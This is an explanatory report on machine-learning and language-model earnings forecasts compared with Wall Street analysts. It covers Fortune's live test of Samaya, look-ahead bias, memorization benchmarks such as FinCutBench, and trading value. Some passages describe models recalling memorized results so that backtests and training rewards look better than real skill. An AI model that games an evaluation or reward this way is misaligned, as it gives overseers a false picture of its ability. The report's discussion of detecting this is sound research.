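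Zhou compared this combined forecast with the analysts' median at four dates, from the end of the previous quarter to the end of the quarter itself. On average, the model's errors were 15% to 30% smaller, depending on the date. At the earliest date, the model had the smaller typical error for at least three-quarters of the companies. By the end of the quarter, that share had fallen but was still well over half.

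Many of those differences were too small to rule out chance. At the end of the quarter, the model was significantly more accurate for 25% of companies and significantly less accurate for 4%. With a 5% significance level, chance alone could produce about 4% in each direction, which could explain the analysts' wins but not the model's 25%.

The published version reports a smaller advantage. The model's errors were 10% smaller than the analysts' and 36% smaller than those of a model that used only past earnings, according to Alpha Architect's *Automated Earnings Forecasts* (2018), an asset manager's summary of the paper. The model did best when analysts disagreed and when companies were smaller. The average of the model's and analysts' forecasts was consistently better than the analysts' forecasts alone, so each contained information the other lacked.

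Two features of the comparison favored the model. In Zhou's version, the analysts' median used every forecast published up to each of the four dates, so it may have included old estimates. Even the latest date was weeks before most companies report. In *Fortune*'s test, analysts had almost four more weeks after the quarter ended to revise their numbers.

In a working paper, *Can we Automate Earnings Forecasts and Beat Analysts?*, Ball, Ghysels and Zhou suggest using the method mainly for small and foreign companies that few or no analysts follow. A bank can't afford an analyst for every such company, but running a model on one more costs almost nothing.

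### Correcting analysts instead of replacing them

More powerful machine learning alone didn't put models ahead of analysts. *Using Machine Learning to Forecast Future Earnings* (2020) used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each meant to correct the errors of those before it. The model only had to predict which of three, six or nine ranges a company's earnings growth would fall in, but it did much worse than the analysts' consensus. The paper gives the long-standing explanation that analysts have information that isn't in the accounts.

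*Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) used a neural network designed for sequences, such as a company's past results. For quarterly EPS, its typical error was more than six percentage points smaller than the random walk's, but it was still less precise than analysts. It was less biased than they were, though, which suggests using such models to estimate how far off the analysts are instead.

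*Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) estimated the bias in analysts' earnings forecasts before companies reported. It used a random forest to forecast earnings from the analysts' forecasts, the company's latest earnings, its share price, 67 financial ratios and four measures of the economy. The paper treated the random forest's forecast as an unbiased benchmark and used the gap between it and the analysts' forecast as the estimate of their bias.

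A random forest is an average of many decision trees. In one example from the paper, a tree first divides companies by whether their last EPS was above a cutoff close to the average. If the tree stopped there, it would forecast EPS of $0.73 for companies above the cutoff and $0.06 for those below. But it divides each group again, by share price for example, and continues for up to seven steps. The forecast for a company is the average EPS of past companies that ended up in the same group. Van Binsbergen and colleagues averaged 2,000 trees, each built from a different random 1% of the data, so that errors specific to single trees would mostly cancel out.

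They repeated this every month from 1986 to 2019, usually training on the most recent year of data, and had more than a million forecasts at each horizon:

| Forecast horizon | Analysts' average error per share | Random forest's average error per share | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | +2.8 cents | 0.0 cents | 6% |
| Two quarters | +5.3 cents | −0.1 cents | 8% |
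| Three quarters | +7.2 cents | +0.2 cents | 8% |
| One year | +15.4 cents | +2.7 cents | 2% |
| Two years | +38.4 cents | −0.4 cents | 6% |

The random forest removed nearly all of the average bias but made individual forecasts only slightly more accurate. Mean squared error exaggerates the improvement because it squares each miss. Its square root, which is in dollars, fell from about 28.5 cents to 27.6 cents for next-quarter forecasts.

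The random forest's most important input was the forecasts of the analysts it was compared with, ahead of past earnings and the share price. Van Binsbergen and colleagues conclude that analysts have information that the other data don't contain.

Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa dispute even this modest result in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (2025), arguing that look-ahead bias affected the original forecasts. They find that without this bias, the trading profits disappear and simple linear models forecast as accurately as the random forest. If they are right, the improvement came from correcting the analysts' estimates, and using a random forest to do so added little.

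Analysts in this study were too optimistic on average, even one quarter ahead, although a high share of companies beat the consensus. Both can be true because the forecasts date from up to several months before the release, when analysts may have barely begun to lower their estimates, and because a few very bad results can pull the average below the typical outcome. The sample also goes far beyond the S&P 500, and the optimism was greater for smaller companies. A forecaster who learned from these data to lower every estimate would have lost most of the cases in *Fortune*'s test, where a small increase was more likely to win.

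### When people add something

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang compared human analysts with an AI analyst they built, which used company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. They also looked at what knowledge analysts have that a machine lacks. The humans and the AI predicted share prices a year ahead, which are harder to predict than next quarter's earnings, so the results may not fully apply to earnings estimates.

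The AI analyst beat most of the human analysts. It did best when information was plentiful and public, which suits a machine that can read everything a company files. People did better when the forecast depended on knowing how a business or industry works, such as when a company's value lay in patents, brands or other intangible assets, or when it was in financial distress. The past accounts of a company close to bankruptcy contain few useful precedents, and its future may depend on negotiations with its lenders.

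Combining machine and analyst forecasts gave better results than the machine alone and avoided many of its worst errors. For Yum Brands, Samaya's forecast was 14 cents too low and the analysts' was seven cents too low. A simple average of the two, $1.455, would have been closer than Samaya's forecast but still worse than the consensus. Averaging can also mean giving up a better forecast. At UPS, the average of $1.635 would have beaten the consensus but been less accurate than Samaya's forecast.

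Analysts whose employers had invested in AI also caught up with the machine once they had new kinds of data. The benchmark therefore changes as analysts get better tools. Morgan Stanley's analysts already have Samaya's research assistant, so part of the consensus in *Fortune*'s test may have come from people working with AI.

### Better averages and bigger crowds

Averaging the same analyst estimates more carefully can improve on the consensus without a new forecast. LSEG does this in its weighted consensus, the StarMine SmartEstimate.

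*Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018) tests how much such weighting can achieve. It predicts each analyst's error from facts such as the age of the forecast and the size of the analyst's firm. Analysts with predicted errors at or above the average get no weight, and the rest get more weight the further below the average they are. Suppose four analysts have predicted errors of two, three, four and seven cents. The average is four, so the last two get no weight. In the simplest version of the formula, the first analyst counts twice as much as the second.

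Reweighting analysts' forecasts made the consensus only 3% to 5% more accurate. The study concludes that analysts differ only modestly in skill, at least as far as their records show. By Roberts's figures, the consensus for UPS was five cents too low, so a 5% improvement would have reduced the error by a quarter of a cent. Samaya's forecast was three cents better, so reweighting is unlikely to explain its wider margins. Reweighting could still beat the consensus in many cases under *Fortune*'s scoring, which doesn't take margins into account.

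Leigh Drogen founded Estimize in 2011 to collect forecasts from anyone who wanted to give one, including students, private investors and professionals. By 2015, more than 12,000 people were submitting estimates for 1,500 companies each quarter (Elmer-DeWitt, 2015, *Crowdsourcing Apple's earnings*). Contributors are mostly anonymous and don't need the goodwill of a company's executives, so they have less reason than a bank's analyst to publish a number that the company can beat.

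Jame, Johnston, Markov and Wolfe studied about 51,000 of these forecasts in *The Value of Crowdsourced Earnings Forecasts* (2016). The crowd's estimates helped predict earnings even for someone who already had the analysts' consensus, and they helped more when more people contributed. As with Ball and Ghysels's model, the gain came from adding a second source of information. The study treats the crowd as a supplement to analysts and doesn't suggest it could replace them.

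### Fortune's Apple contests

*Fortune* had run similar contests before it tested Samaya. For years, its Apple columnist, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, collected forecasts of the company's quarterly results from Wall Street analysts and from independents, including bloggers, podcasters and private investors, and ranked them all by accuracy. Two contests in 2015 show how much the ranking could change in three months.

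In July, Apple reported EPS of $1.85 on revenue of $49.605 billion. Estimize's consensus, drawn from more than 500 people, was $1.86 on $49.586 billion. Elmer-DeWitt reported in *Here are the best and worst Apple analysts for Q3 2015* that this was closer than the estimates from *Fortune*'s professionals, its independents or the two groups combined. Both groups overestimated Apple's results that quarter, though two independents forecast EPS to the cent.

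In October, nearly 1,200 people contributed to Estimize's forecast of Apple's earnings per share. Their consensus was $1.92, four cents below the actual $1.96. *Fortune* reported that eight of the ten best forecasters on its panel were independents and the 12 worst were all professionals. Three of the professionals shared the lowest forecast, $1.83.

Elmer-DeWitt describes the independents as habitually bullish about Apple. That would have helped them in October, when Wall Street was pessimistic and Apple did well, and hurt them in July. Their success in October may reflect the quarter as much as their skill. Optimistic forecasters similarly had an easier time in the autumn of 2026.

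Individual records were no steadier. Horace Dediu, an independent, overestimated Apple's revenue by close to $4 billion in July and had one of the two best revenue forecasts in October. But Turley Muller, another independent, forecast EPS exactly in both quarters. With dozens of contestants, one may do that by luck, and it would take results from more quarters to tell whether Muller was unusually good.

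These contests covered one company at a time, so they are weaker evidence than the Samaya test, which covered 50. But *Fortune* repeated the contests and published the full list of forecasts each time, which it has not yet done for the Samaya test.

### Large companies, just before the release

Across these studies, analysts are hardest to beat just before an earnings release and at large, established companies that many analysts cover. Models do better further ahead of a release, at smaller companies and where analysts disagree. *Fortune* tested Samaya on 50 big companies, in some cases perhaps only a day before they reported. Based on this research, Samaya should have had a small advantage at best.

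By a rough calculation, a model whose errors are typically 10% smaller than the consensus's, as in Ball and Ghysels's study, would beat the consensus in only 27 to 29 of 50 cases. To beat it in 40, the model's errors would have to be roughly 45% to 65% smaller. The calculation assumes that both sets of errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, and that they have a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 because the same surprises affect both.

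Samaya's mean error on the five published companies was 54% smaller, which fits the calculation, but Roberts picked those five for an article. The calculation also assumes that the consensus is too high as often as it is too low. It is usually too low for large companies, so a forecaster can win 40 cases with a much smaller improvement, or almost none. Samaya may be far better than the earlier models, the bias of the consensus may explain a good part of its score, or both.

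The research gives some support to Raghu's view, reported by Roberts, that heavy private research on very big companies explains the losses. Studies since the 1980s have found that analysts' lead over models grows with company size, but the effect was small in Zhou's sample, which, like *Fortune*'s, was mostly larger companies. Cao and colleagues found that their AI analyst did best when public information was plentiful, which in one respect points the other way, because the biggest companies publish the most.

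How much analysts disagree may predict Samaya's failures better than company size does. When 40 analysts have nearly the same estimate for a company, they may all have good information, leaving a model little to add. Estimates that are far apart can't all be close to the actual figure, and their average is more likely to be wrong by enough for a model to improve on it. Data firms publish the highest and lowest estimates for each company, so Samaya could check whether its ten failures came mainly where analysts agreed.

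## How well do language models forecast earnings, and how can one tell?

Researchers can fairly test a random walk forecast on 1995 earnings because it uses only 1994 earnings. But if a language model's training data runs to 2026, it probably includes the 1995 results, and the model may reproduce them even when researchers give it only documents from 1994.

This kind of look-ahead bias is harder to remove than the kind found in ordinary statistical models. Someone who accidentally feeds next quarter's sales into a statistical model can delete them and start again. With a language model, even if every document in the test predates the forecast, later information may remain in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

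*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) describes an early way to detect when a model uses information from after the date of its forecast. A model that predicts an event no one could have foreseen at the time must have later information. When Sarkar and Vafa had models predict companies' risks from earnings calls held before the pandemic, the answers included COVID-19.

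### How much models remember

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu measured recall directly in *The Memorization Problem*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only the name of a statistic and a date, and asked for the value. The model's training data contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff of October 2023.

| Figure | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
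| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 closing level | 0.6% | 16.9% |

For individual shares, language models' recall was better for prominent companies and recent periods. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with more than 197,000 questions about the past finances of US listed companies and found that their knowledge of company accounts also varies by year, company and market attention. Recall therefore probably affects a backtest on Coca-Cola or Amazon more than one on a small manufacturer.

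In a variation on the S&P 500 test, GPT-4o also received the index's level on the two previous days. Its average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after, a small difference because yesterday's level is already a good guess for today's. But it got the direction of the day's move right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after. Similarly, a model given the analysts' consensus will have a small error whether or not it remembers the result, and memory will mostly affect whether its forecast falls on the right side of the consensus. *Fortune* counted wins, which rewards being on the right side, so a backtest scored the same way could make a model that remembers results seem better at forecasting than it is.

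Lopez-Lira and his co-authors also prove that one can't tell from a model's answers how well it would have forecast without knowledge of later events. A correct forecast could come from either skill or recall. A poor forecast doesn't rule out recall, because the model may have memorized the number and still answer as an uninformed forecaster would. Even when a model fails to recall a figure, a differently worded question might elicit it.

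### Instructions and masks

Telling a model to ignore later events did not work when *The Memorization Problem* tried it. The paper asked GPT-4o whether US growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter and told it to use nothing from after 2010. The model was right in 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters between then and its real cutoff. After the cutoff it was right in 40%, though that figure covers only a handful of quarters.

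Researchers can also hide the company's name, the dates and the numbers to keep the model from recalling the actual result. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors masked an earnings call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen. The remaining text included a large order delayed at the customer's request, a retail network and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o still identified the company and the quarter, the first of 2018. It identified the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also got the quarter and year right 93% of the time.

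Memory doesn't always raise a model's backtest score. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors cite a study in which models forecast better from anonymized headlines than from the originals, even within the training period. General knowledge of the company apparently distracted the models more than their memory of the outcome helped. A researcher therefore can't correct a backtest by subtracting a standard amount from the score.

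A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a recent model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in date order. This removes the bias, but the model is small by current standards, so its accuracy may be a poor guide to how well a leading model forecasts.

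### Testing for recall

Gao and his co-authors instead test whether recall has affected a set of forecasts. They first give a model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the shares rose or fell that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and they add the probabilities it assigns to "up" and "down". The sum, which they call Lookahead Propensity, is near one when the model is very likely to name a direction and near zero when it is very likely to answer "unknown".

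On July 28, 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the company's name, ticker and the date, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to the shares rising. It assigned a probability of 0.97 to an increase in Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2020, which was also right.

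The second step is to fit this equation to many forecasts:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × propensity + d × (forecast × propensity)

If d is positive, the forecasts track outcomes more closely in the cases the model seems to remember. Gao and colleagues found a positive d when Llama used headlines to forecast the next day's share returns. An increase of one standard deviation in propensity strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 32%. When the model used earnings calls to forecast capital spending two quarters ahead, the increase was 12% and only just statistically significant.

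In 2024, after the model's training data ended, the average propensity fell almost to zero and d was no longer significant in the headline test. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because d is hard to estimate when propensity is near zero everywhere and so barely varies. Models may also remember the most dramatic events best, and some of those could have been easier to predict even without memory.

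The same procedure would work for earnings. One could ask a model whether UPS beat the consensus in the third quarter of 2023, then check whether its forecasts are better in the cases where it gives a definite answer. But the procedure depends on models giving an answer when they have one, and some of the newest seem less likely to do so.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026, 200 for each month. One question might be what a central bank decided at that month's meeting. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Models answer without any documents or web access.

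When allowed to say that it didn't know, GPT-6 Astra did so on 96.4% of the questions from 2026 and answered 98.4% of the rest correctly, or about 3.5% of all the questions. When Li and his co-authors removed that option, it answered 53.8% of the same questions correctly. Some of those correct answers were guesses, but guessing alone would have produced less than half as many. A model this cautious might show a low propensity on Gao and colleagues' test even for results it had memorized.

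*FinCutBench* is designed mainly to find the month in which a model's financial knowledge ends. Accuracy is usually high for earlier months, then declines and settles at a lower level. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for instance, fell from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February. The researchers fit a three-part line (flat, falling, flat) to each model's monthly scores and call the first month of the lower level the boundary.

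| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

A backtest of Sol that starts in March 2026, based on OpenAI's date for the model, might include three months partly covered by its training data. The overlap may be smaller for American companies, because Sol's boundary was March 2026 on the US questions alone and June on the Chinese ones. A model may also have learned some facts from after its boundary, because the boundary describes an average over many facts. OpenAI says that some of Astra's training data came from as late as August 6, 2026.

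### Remembering earnings and forecasting them

Li and colleagues then used these dates to compare models' recall of earnings with their forecasts for 50 large US companies. In the recall task, a model received the company's name and the quarter and had to give diluted GAAP EPS, which also counts shares the company may have to issue later. An answer was correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the reported figure, whichever was larger.

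This tolerance is wide enough to include all three EPS forecasts by Samaya that Roberts published, even the one for Yum Brands, and all three of the analysts' estimates. It can be used to identify a model that roughly remembers a result, but it is far too loose to show whether Samaya or the analysts won *Fortune*'s test.

Sol was correct for 87% of results published between May and October 2025, when its knowledge was still good, and for 31% of those published between July and October 2026, after its knowledge boundary. It could have got that 31% right without having seen any of the later results, because a company that earned about $1.00 a share in recent quarters will often earn between $0.90 and $1.10 in the next.

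The later quarters could also have been harder to guess, so Li and his co-authors gave the same questions to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, as a control. Qwen models of that generation scored close to chance on the monthly facts, so the control had little relevant memory to lose. Its recall score fell nine points, from 13% to 4%, while Sol's fell 56 points. The 47-point difference is the estimate of how much Sol's score fell because the later questions were past its knowledge boundary.

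In the forecasting task, the models received documents from before the quarter began. These included results for the latest four quarters, EPS for the same quarter a year earlier, and the company's commentary and guidance. The table gives the share of answers within the tolerance before and after each model's boundary, and the change in percentage points relative to the control.

| Model | Recall, before → after | Relative change | Forecasts, before → after | Relative change |
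|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% → 31% | −47 | 60% → 32% | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% → 25% | −16 | 57% → 27% | −12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40% → 30% | −1 | 52% → 34% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% → 14% | −3 | 54% → 36% | −2 |

If Sol had put the results it remembered into its forecasts, about 87% of its forecasts of the earlier results should have been within the tolerance, but only 60% were. When the researchers added the sentence "Do whatever it takes to give the most accurate answer," the share rose to 65% for the earlier results and from 32% to 37% for the later ones, so the extra accuracy probably didn't come from memory. A model can apparently remember a figure without using it when working from documents. Good recall therefore shows that a backtest could be badly biased, but not how biased it is.

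The researchers' main measure was the size of the forecast error as a share of the company's stock price. For a $100 share, Sol's average error rose from 14 cents to 30, the control's rose from 19 cents to 36, and that of a rule that repeated the EPS of a year earlier rose from 27 cents to 45. Forecasting was harder in 2026, and Sol's error grew by slightly less than the control's. None of the four models showed a significant change relative to the control.

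That result isn't enough to remove the doubt about backtests. With 50 companies, the 95% interval for Sol's relative change runs from an improvement of 5.6 cents to a deterioration of 3.5 cents, which would be a quarter of its earlier error. The conclusion also depends on subtracting one error from the other. In percentage terms, Sol did lose part of its lead, because its error was 26% smaller than the control's before the boundary and only 16% smaller afterwards.

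The later forecasts also had some look-ahead bias. For a quarter running from April to June 2026, the documents stopped on March 31, but Sol's training data extended partway into the spring. That data didn't include the company's results, but it may have included changes in oil prices or interest rates during the quarter. If such information improved the forecasts in both periods, the comparison would understate the total look-ahead bias.

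For all four models, the share of forecasts within the tolerance fell further than the control's, both with and without the extra sentence. This is weak evidence that the models made some use of memory, since only one of the eight differences was significant. But all four models held up better than the control at predicting whether EPS would rise or fall from the year before. Sol's accuracy fell from 88% to 80%, while the control's fell from 88% to 64%. Always predicting a rise would have been right 72% of the time in the later period, so Sol's 80% is a useful but modest gain.

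Li and his co-authors didn't compare the models with analysts. The models' forecasts also came before the quarter started, while Samaya's came after it ended, when both Samaya and the analysts could read three more months of news.

### What recall means for training

Memory also complicates training, because a model can earn rewards by recalling past results. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how developers avoided this by training their forecaster on about 10,000 questions dated from August 2024 to December 2025, all after the model's knowledge cutoff.

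That rule leaves few earnings results to train on. Between those two dates, S&P 500 companies went through five full reporting seasons, which provide about 2,500 EPS results, an eighth of what ten years would give. The most recent models leave even fewer, so a company might do better to start from an older model that was trained before the results came out.

Samaya has also worked on the problem of models answering from memory. "What models remember about earnings", a Samaya research note, describes the company's plans to train models for earnings forecasts. In an earlier benchmark called RealityBench, Samaya used only events from after the training cutoffs of every model involved, so that no system could recall the answers. This is the standard precaution, but Samaya has not said whether it followed it in training the model that made the forecasts for *Fortune*. If it didn't, the live test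 would have exposed the weakness, because a model that had learned only to recall past results could not have known ones that were still unreported.

### Language models against analysts

In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4 companies' accounts in a standard format, without names or dates, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. They reported that it was more accurate than analysts. A company is harder for a model to recognize from accounts without any text than from an earnings call, so masking is more convincing here than it was for Ethan Allen.

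Later work raised doubts. *The Memorization Problem* cites a study in which altering the financial statements reduced language models' accuracy to that of random guessing, and the researchers suspected memorization. But if forecasts from altered accounts are scored against the company's real earnings, even a forecaster that has memorized nothing will do worse, because it is working from false figures. The size of the drop depends on how large the changes were.

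In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, testing 13 freely available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on quarterly filings from 2001 to 2024. They gave each model the section of the filing in which managers discuss the company's results, the company's ranking on measures such as revenue growth and debt, and the analysts' consensus. Each model then forecast GAAP EPS for the next quarter.

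The best models were closer to the reported figure than the median individual analyst in about 40% to 43% of cases, and closer than the best analyst in 22% to 25%. On average, the models' forecasts were slightly more pessimistic than the typical analyst's. But they were often far from every analyst's estimate, and only 41% fell between the lowest and highest.

Beating the median analyst is usually easier than beating the consensus, because averaging cancels some of the analysts' errors. Suppose three analysts forecast $0.90, $1.00 and $1.10, and the company reports $1.02. Their errors are 12, two and eight cents, so the median error is eight. A model that forecasts $1.07 is off by five cents and beats the median analyst. But it loses under *Fortune*'s rules, because the consensus of $1.00 is off by only two cents. The models therefore probably beat the consensus less than 40% of the time,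 compared with 80% for Samaya.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to state an adjustment to the consensus instead of a complete forecast. Models saw the consensus in both versions, so only the form of the answer changed. The adjusted forecasts were more like analysts' forecasts, with 59.5% inside the analysts' range, but their average error was significantly larger. They still beat the median analyst about as often as the complete forecasts did. A few very large errors probably explain this, since the instructions allowed adjustments of up to $3 a share, more than many companies earn in a quarter.

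The consensus is still a reasonable place to start, since a model that always answered "no change" would have matched it exactly. These models made the consensus less accurate because they couldn't predict when it was wrong or by how much. If Samaya's model does start from the consensus, it needs to be able to predict both.

The models in this study had several handicaps that Samaya's system did not. They were small, had no special training for the task and couldn't search for information. Each worked from one filing, cut to 12,000 words if it was longer, and had no news from the weeks before the next results. They also had to forecast GAAP EPS, so a one-off item such as Yum Brands' sale of Pizza Hut would count against them however well they predicted restaurant sales.

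On the other hand, the models had advantages over the analysts. They read a filing that came out after the analysts had made their forecasts, and they may have remembered some results, since many of the filings were from years their training covered. Wang and his co-authors checked for recall by removing names and dates in a separate task, in which one model ranked companies by their share-price reaction. Its score fell only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.072 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. But the test left all the other numbers in the filings and didn't involve forecasting EPS. If memory did help the models, the 40% to 43% overstates their forecasting ability.

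Five of the 13 models had extra training in finance. Only one of these, Llama-Fin-8B, beat the median analyst more than half the time (52.5%) when adjusting the consensus. This result doesn't support Samaya's early bet on specialized models, though none of the five had been trained specifically to predict reported earnings.

There is less evidence on leading models. *FinCutBench* tests recent models but does not compare them with analysts. Wang and colleagues make that comparison, but they did not test large models. Public logs such as Wall Street Arena's could provide a comparison of leading models with analysts, but the 14 stocks in its January 2026 log are too few to rank forecasters.

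### What a live test rules out

Roberts avoided the problem of recall by asking for forecasts of results that companies hadn't yet published. He therefore didn't need to know Samaya's knowledge cutoff, mask any names or rely on an instruction to forget, and he could test a system whose workings were secret.

Samaya's model could still draw on its memory of earlier quarters. It may have learned that one company nearly always beats the consensus by a few cents, or that another tends to disappoint after a strong summer. Using such patterns in a live test is part of forecasting, and an analyst with 20 years' experience of a company does the same. In a backtest, nobody could tell whether the model was using these patterns or recalling the actual result.

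Live tests can still mislead because later forecasts can draw on more news. Companies that reported on November 5 did so after hundreds of others, including competitors and customers whose results were a good guide to theirs. Using those results isn't look-ahead bias, because they were public, but it would give whoever forecast last an advantage, regardless of skill.

It is also unclear what Samaya's software could look up on the day of the forecast, because Raghu's remark about private research concerned the training material. If the software drew on the brokers' research that Samaya's commercial product can search, the test compared analysts with a system that was using some of their own work. The design also couldn't rule out that Samaya's staff changed a few forecasts before sending them.

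The main disadvantage of live tests is that they are slow. A test needs about 190 independent cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster with a true win rate of 60% from a coin toss, and companies that report in the same season aren't independent. A backtest can supply thousands of cases from many economic conditions in an afternoon. Its results are useful for choosing between versions of a system, but they shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how well the system will do next quarter.

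Researchers can get some of the benefits of both by keeping a model fixed and testing it only on quarters that began after its knowledge boundary. Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 have boundaries in June 2026, so their first such quarter is the one *Fortune* used. Anyone with the list of 50 companies could still give these models documents from before each earnings release, block access to anything later and score their forecasts against the same consensus. If a general model that anyone can rent also beat the consensus in about 40 cases, Samaya's score would reflect the state of AI more than anything special about its system.

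## Can investors profit from a better earnings forecast?

Roberts compared Samaya's forecasts with companies' results, not with their share prices. An investor makes money from a forecast only if it differs from what other investors already expect and the share price then moves in the direction the forecast implied. A forecast can be closer to the actual result than the consensus was without meeting either condition.

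### The whisper number

The whisper number is the unofficial result that investors expect, as opposed to the consensus that data firms publish. Investors may not agree on it. For large US companies it is probably above the consensus most of the time, because investors know that about four in five of these companies beat the consensus on EPS. If share prices reflected only the consensus, anyone could buy shares in every company just before its results and usually sell them at a profit the next day. Investors who noticed this would keep buying until prices reflected the usual beat.

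Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's quarterly EPS is $1.00, but investors expect $1.06. They value the company at 20 times its annual profit and expect every quarter to be about the same, so the share price is 20 × 4 × $1.06, or $84.80. The company then reports $1.03. It has beaten the consensus by 3%, but investors now expect only $1.03 a quarter, so the share price falls 2.8% to $82.40.

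A forecaster who predicted exactly $1.03 would win this case under *Fortune*'s rules, but an investor who bought the shares because that forecast was above the consensus would lose money. An investor who knew the whisper number would instead sell the shares short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

Shares sometimes fall even when a company's earnings beat estimates. In January 2026, *Fortune* reported that this had happened to the software company ServiceNow. The whisper number may have been high, or investors may have disliked something else in the announcement.

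The upward-adjustment rule might have won about as many cases as Samaya did, but it would be useless to a trader if stock prices already account for companies' tendency to beat estimates. The same goes for any part of Samaya's score that comes from this tendency. To be profitable, Samaya's forecasts have to identify which companies will do better or worse against estimates than usual.

### How much surprises move prices

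Even someone who knew every earnings surprise in advance would often be wrong about the share price. The surprise explains only about 5% of the variation in same-day returns around announcements (the R² of a regression), according to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*. Adding everything else that researchers have learned over the years raises this to only about 8%, according to UChicago News' *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*.

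A rough calculation shows what 5% means for a trader, assuming that surprises and share-price moves both follow bell curves and that the moves have a standard deviation of 6%. A trader who knows every surprise in advance buys when the surprise will be larger than usual and sells short when it will be smaller. She gets the direction of the price move right about 57% of the time and gains about 1.1% per trade on average, before costs. That is a lot for a position held for a day, but any single trade is close to a gamble. With a forecast that has a correlation of 0.5 with the actual surprise, she is right 54% of the time and gains about 0.5%.

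*Huge If True* (Graeber, Roth and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly 250,000 earnings announcements by US companies from 1984 to 2023, found that share prices responded steeply to small surprises but much less to each additional cent of a large one. On average, an additional surprise of ten cents on a $100 share went with an additional return of about 0.2% over the five days around the announcement.

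Their explanation is that investors don't know how much a dollar of extra profit is worth. A standard formula values a company at next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. At a 9% discount rate, each dollar of lasting annual profit is worth $20 if growth is 4% and $25 if growth is 5%. A dollar earned only once is worth about a dollar. If a huge earnings surprise were lasting, it would imply an implausible change in the company's value, so investors infer that much of it probably won't last.

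Graeber and his co-authors also tested this on almost 900 Americans with trading accounts, who forecast how five real companies' shares would react to possible earnings results. About half of them had extra text to read and only 40 seconds to answer. Compared with the other group's forecasts, theirs responded about a quarter less to earnings news overall, but about a quarter more to small surprises. The researchers found a similar pattern among companies that are hard to value.

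For a trader, predicting which side of the consensus a close result will fall on may be worth more than predicting the exact size of a big beat. *Fortune*'s scoring required Samaya to be on the right side, so it tested some of what matters to a trader. The steep price response near the consensus also suggests that investors care about the published consensus, even when they privately expect a different result.

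### What AI models can learn from an announcement

Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, tested how much more of the share-price move a language model could explain if it read the whole announcement. They gave three leading models the transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked them to predict the market's reaction. The models made their predictions in real time, which rules out look-ahead bias. Koijen and Levy compared the predictions with each share's abnormal return, the part of its move that general market factors don't account for. LeCompte (2026), in *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs*, reports that the sample contained 1,849 announcements from the fourth quarter of 2025.

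Adding the models' answers to the earnings surprise raised R² to between 11% and 16%, depending on the model. Summaries about 28 times shorter than the transcripts worked almost as well, with an R² of 11% to 15%.

Koijen and Levy then tried two ways of improving the instructions automatically. The first reviewed the model's past mistakes and rewrote the instructions to avoid them. This reduced the average squared error by about 30% during training, mainly by correcting a general bias in the predictions rather than telling companies apart better. The second added to a rulebook after each success or failure. With this rulebook, Claude Opus 4.5 explained about 17% of the variation. The paper's abstract gives a figure of close to 20% for the best systems.

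The models' lessons are recorded in rewritten instructions that people can read. The instructions were to assume that good news is already "priced in", because investors expect public companies to grow and beat estimates. Record profits and 20% growth counted as neutral news, and a beat with unchanged guidance was a reason shares might not move or might even fall. The program derived this reasoning, which resembles the whisper-number argument, from its own errors.

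Explaining a share price move after the news is much easier than predicting it. Koijen and Levy's models use what executives said on the call, and by then the price has usually reacted to the results. An R² of 17% therefore doesn't mean anyone could have made money. To profit, a trader would have to predict what the executives would say. Samaya's forecast came early enough to trade on, but it covered only one figure, and the surprise in that figure explains little of the move.

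In July 2026, Koijen and Levy opened their benchmark to the public as a contest sponsored by the trading firm Optiver. More than 200 people joined in the first week, and there were over 40 active entries. The contest tests how well developers' models interpret earnings news live, though again only after the news is out.

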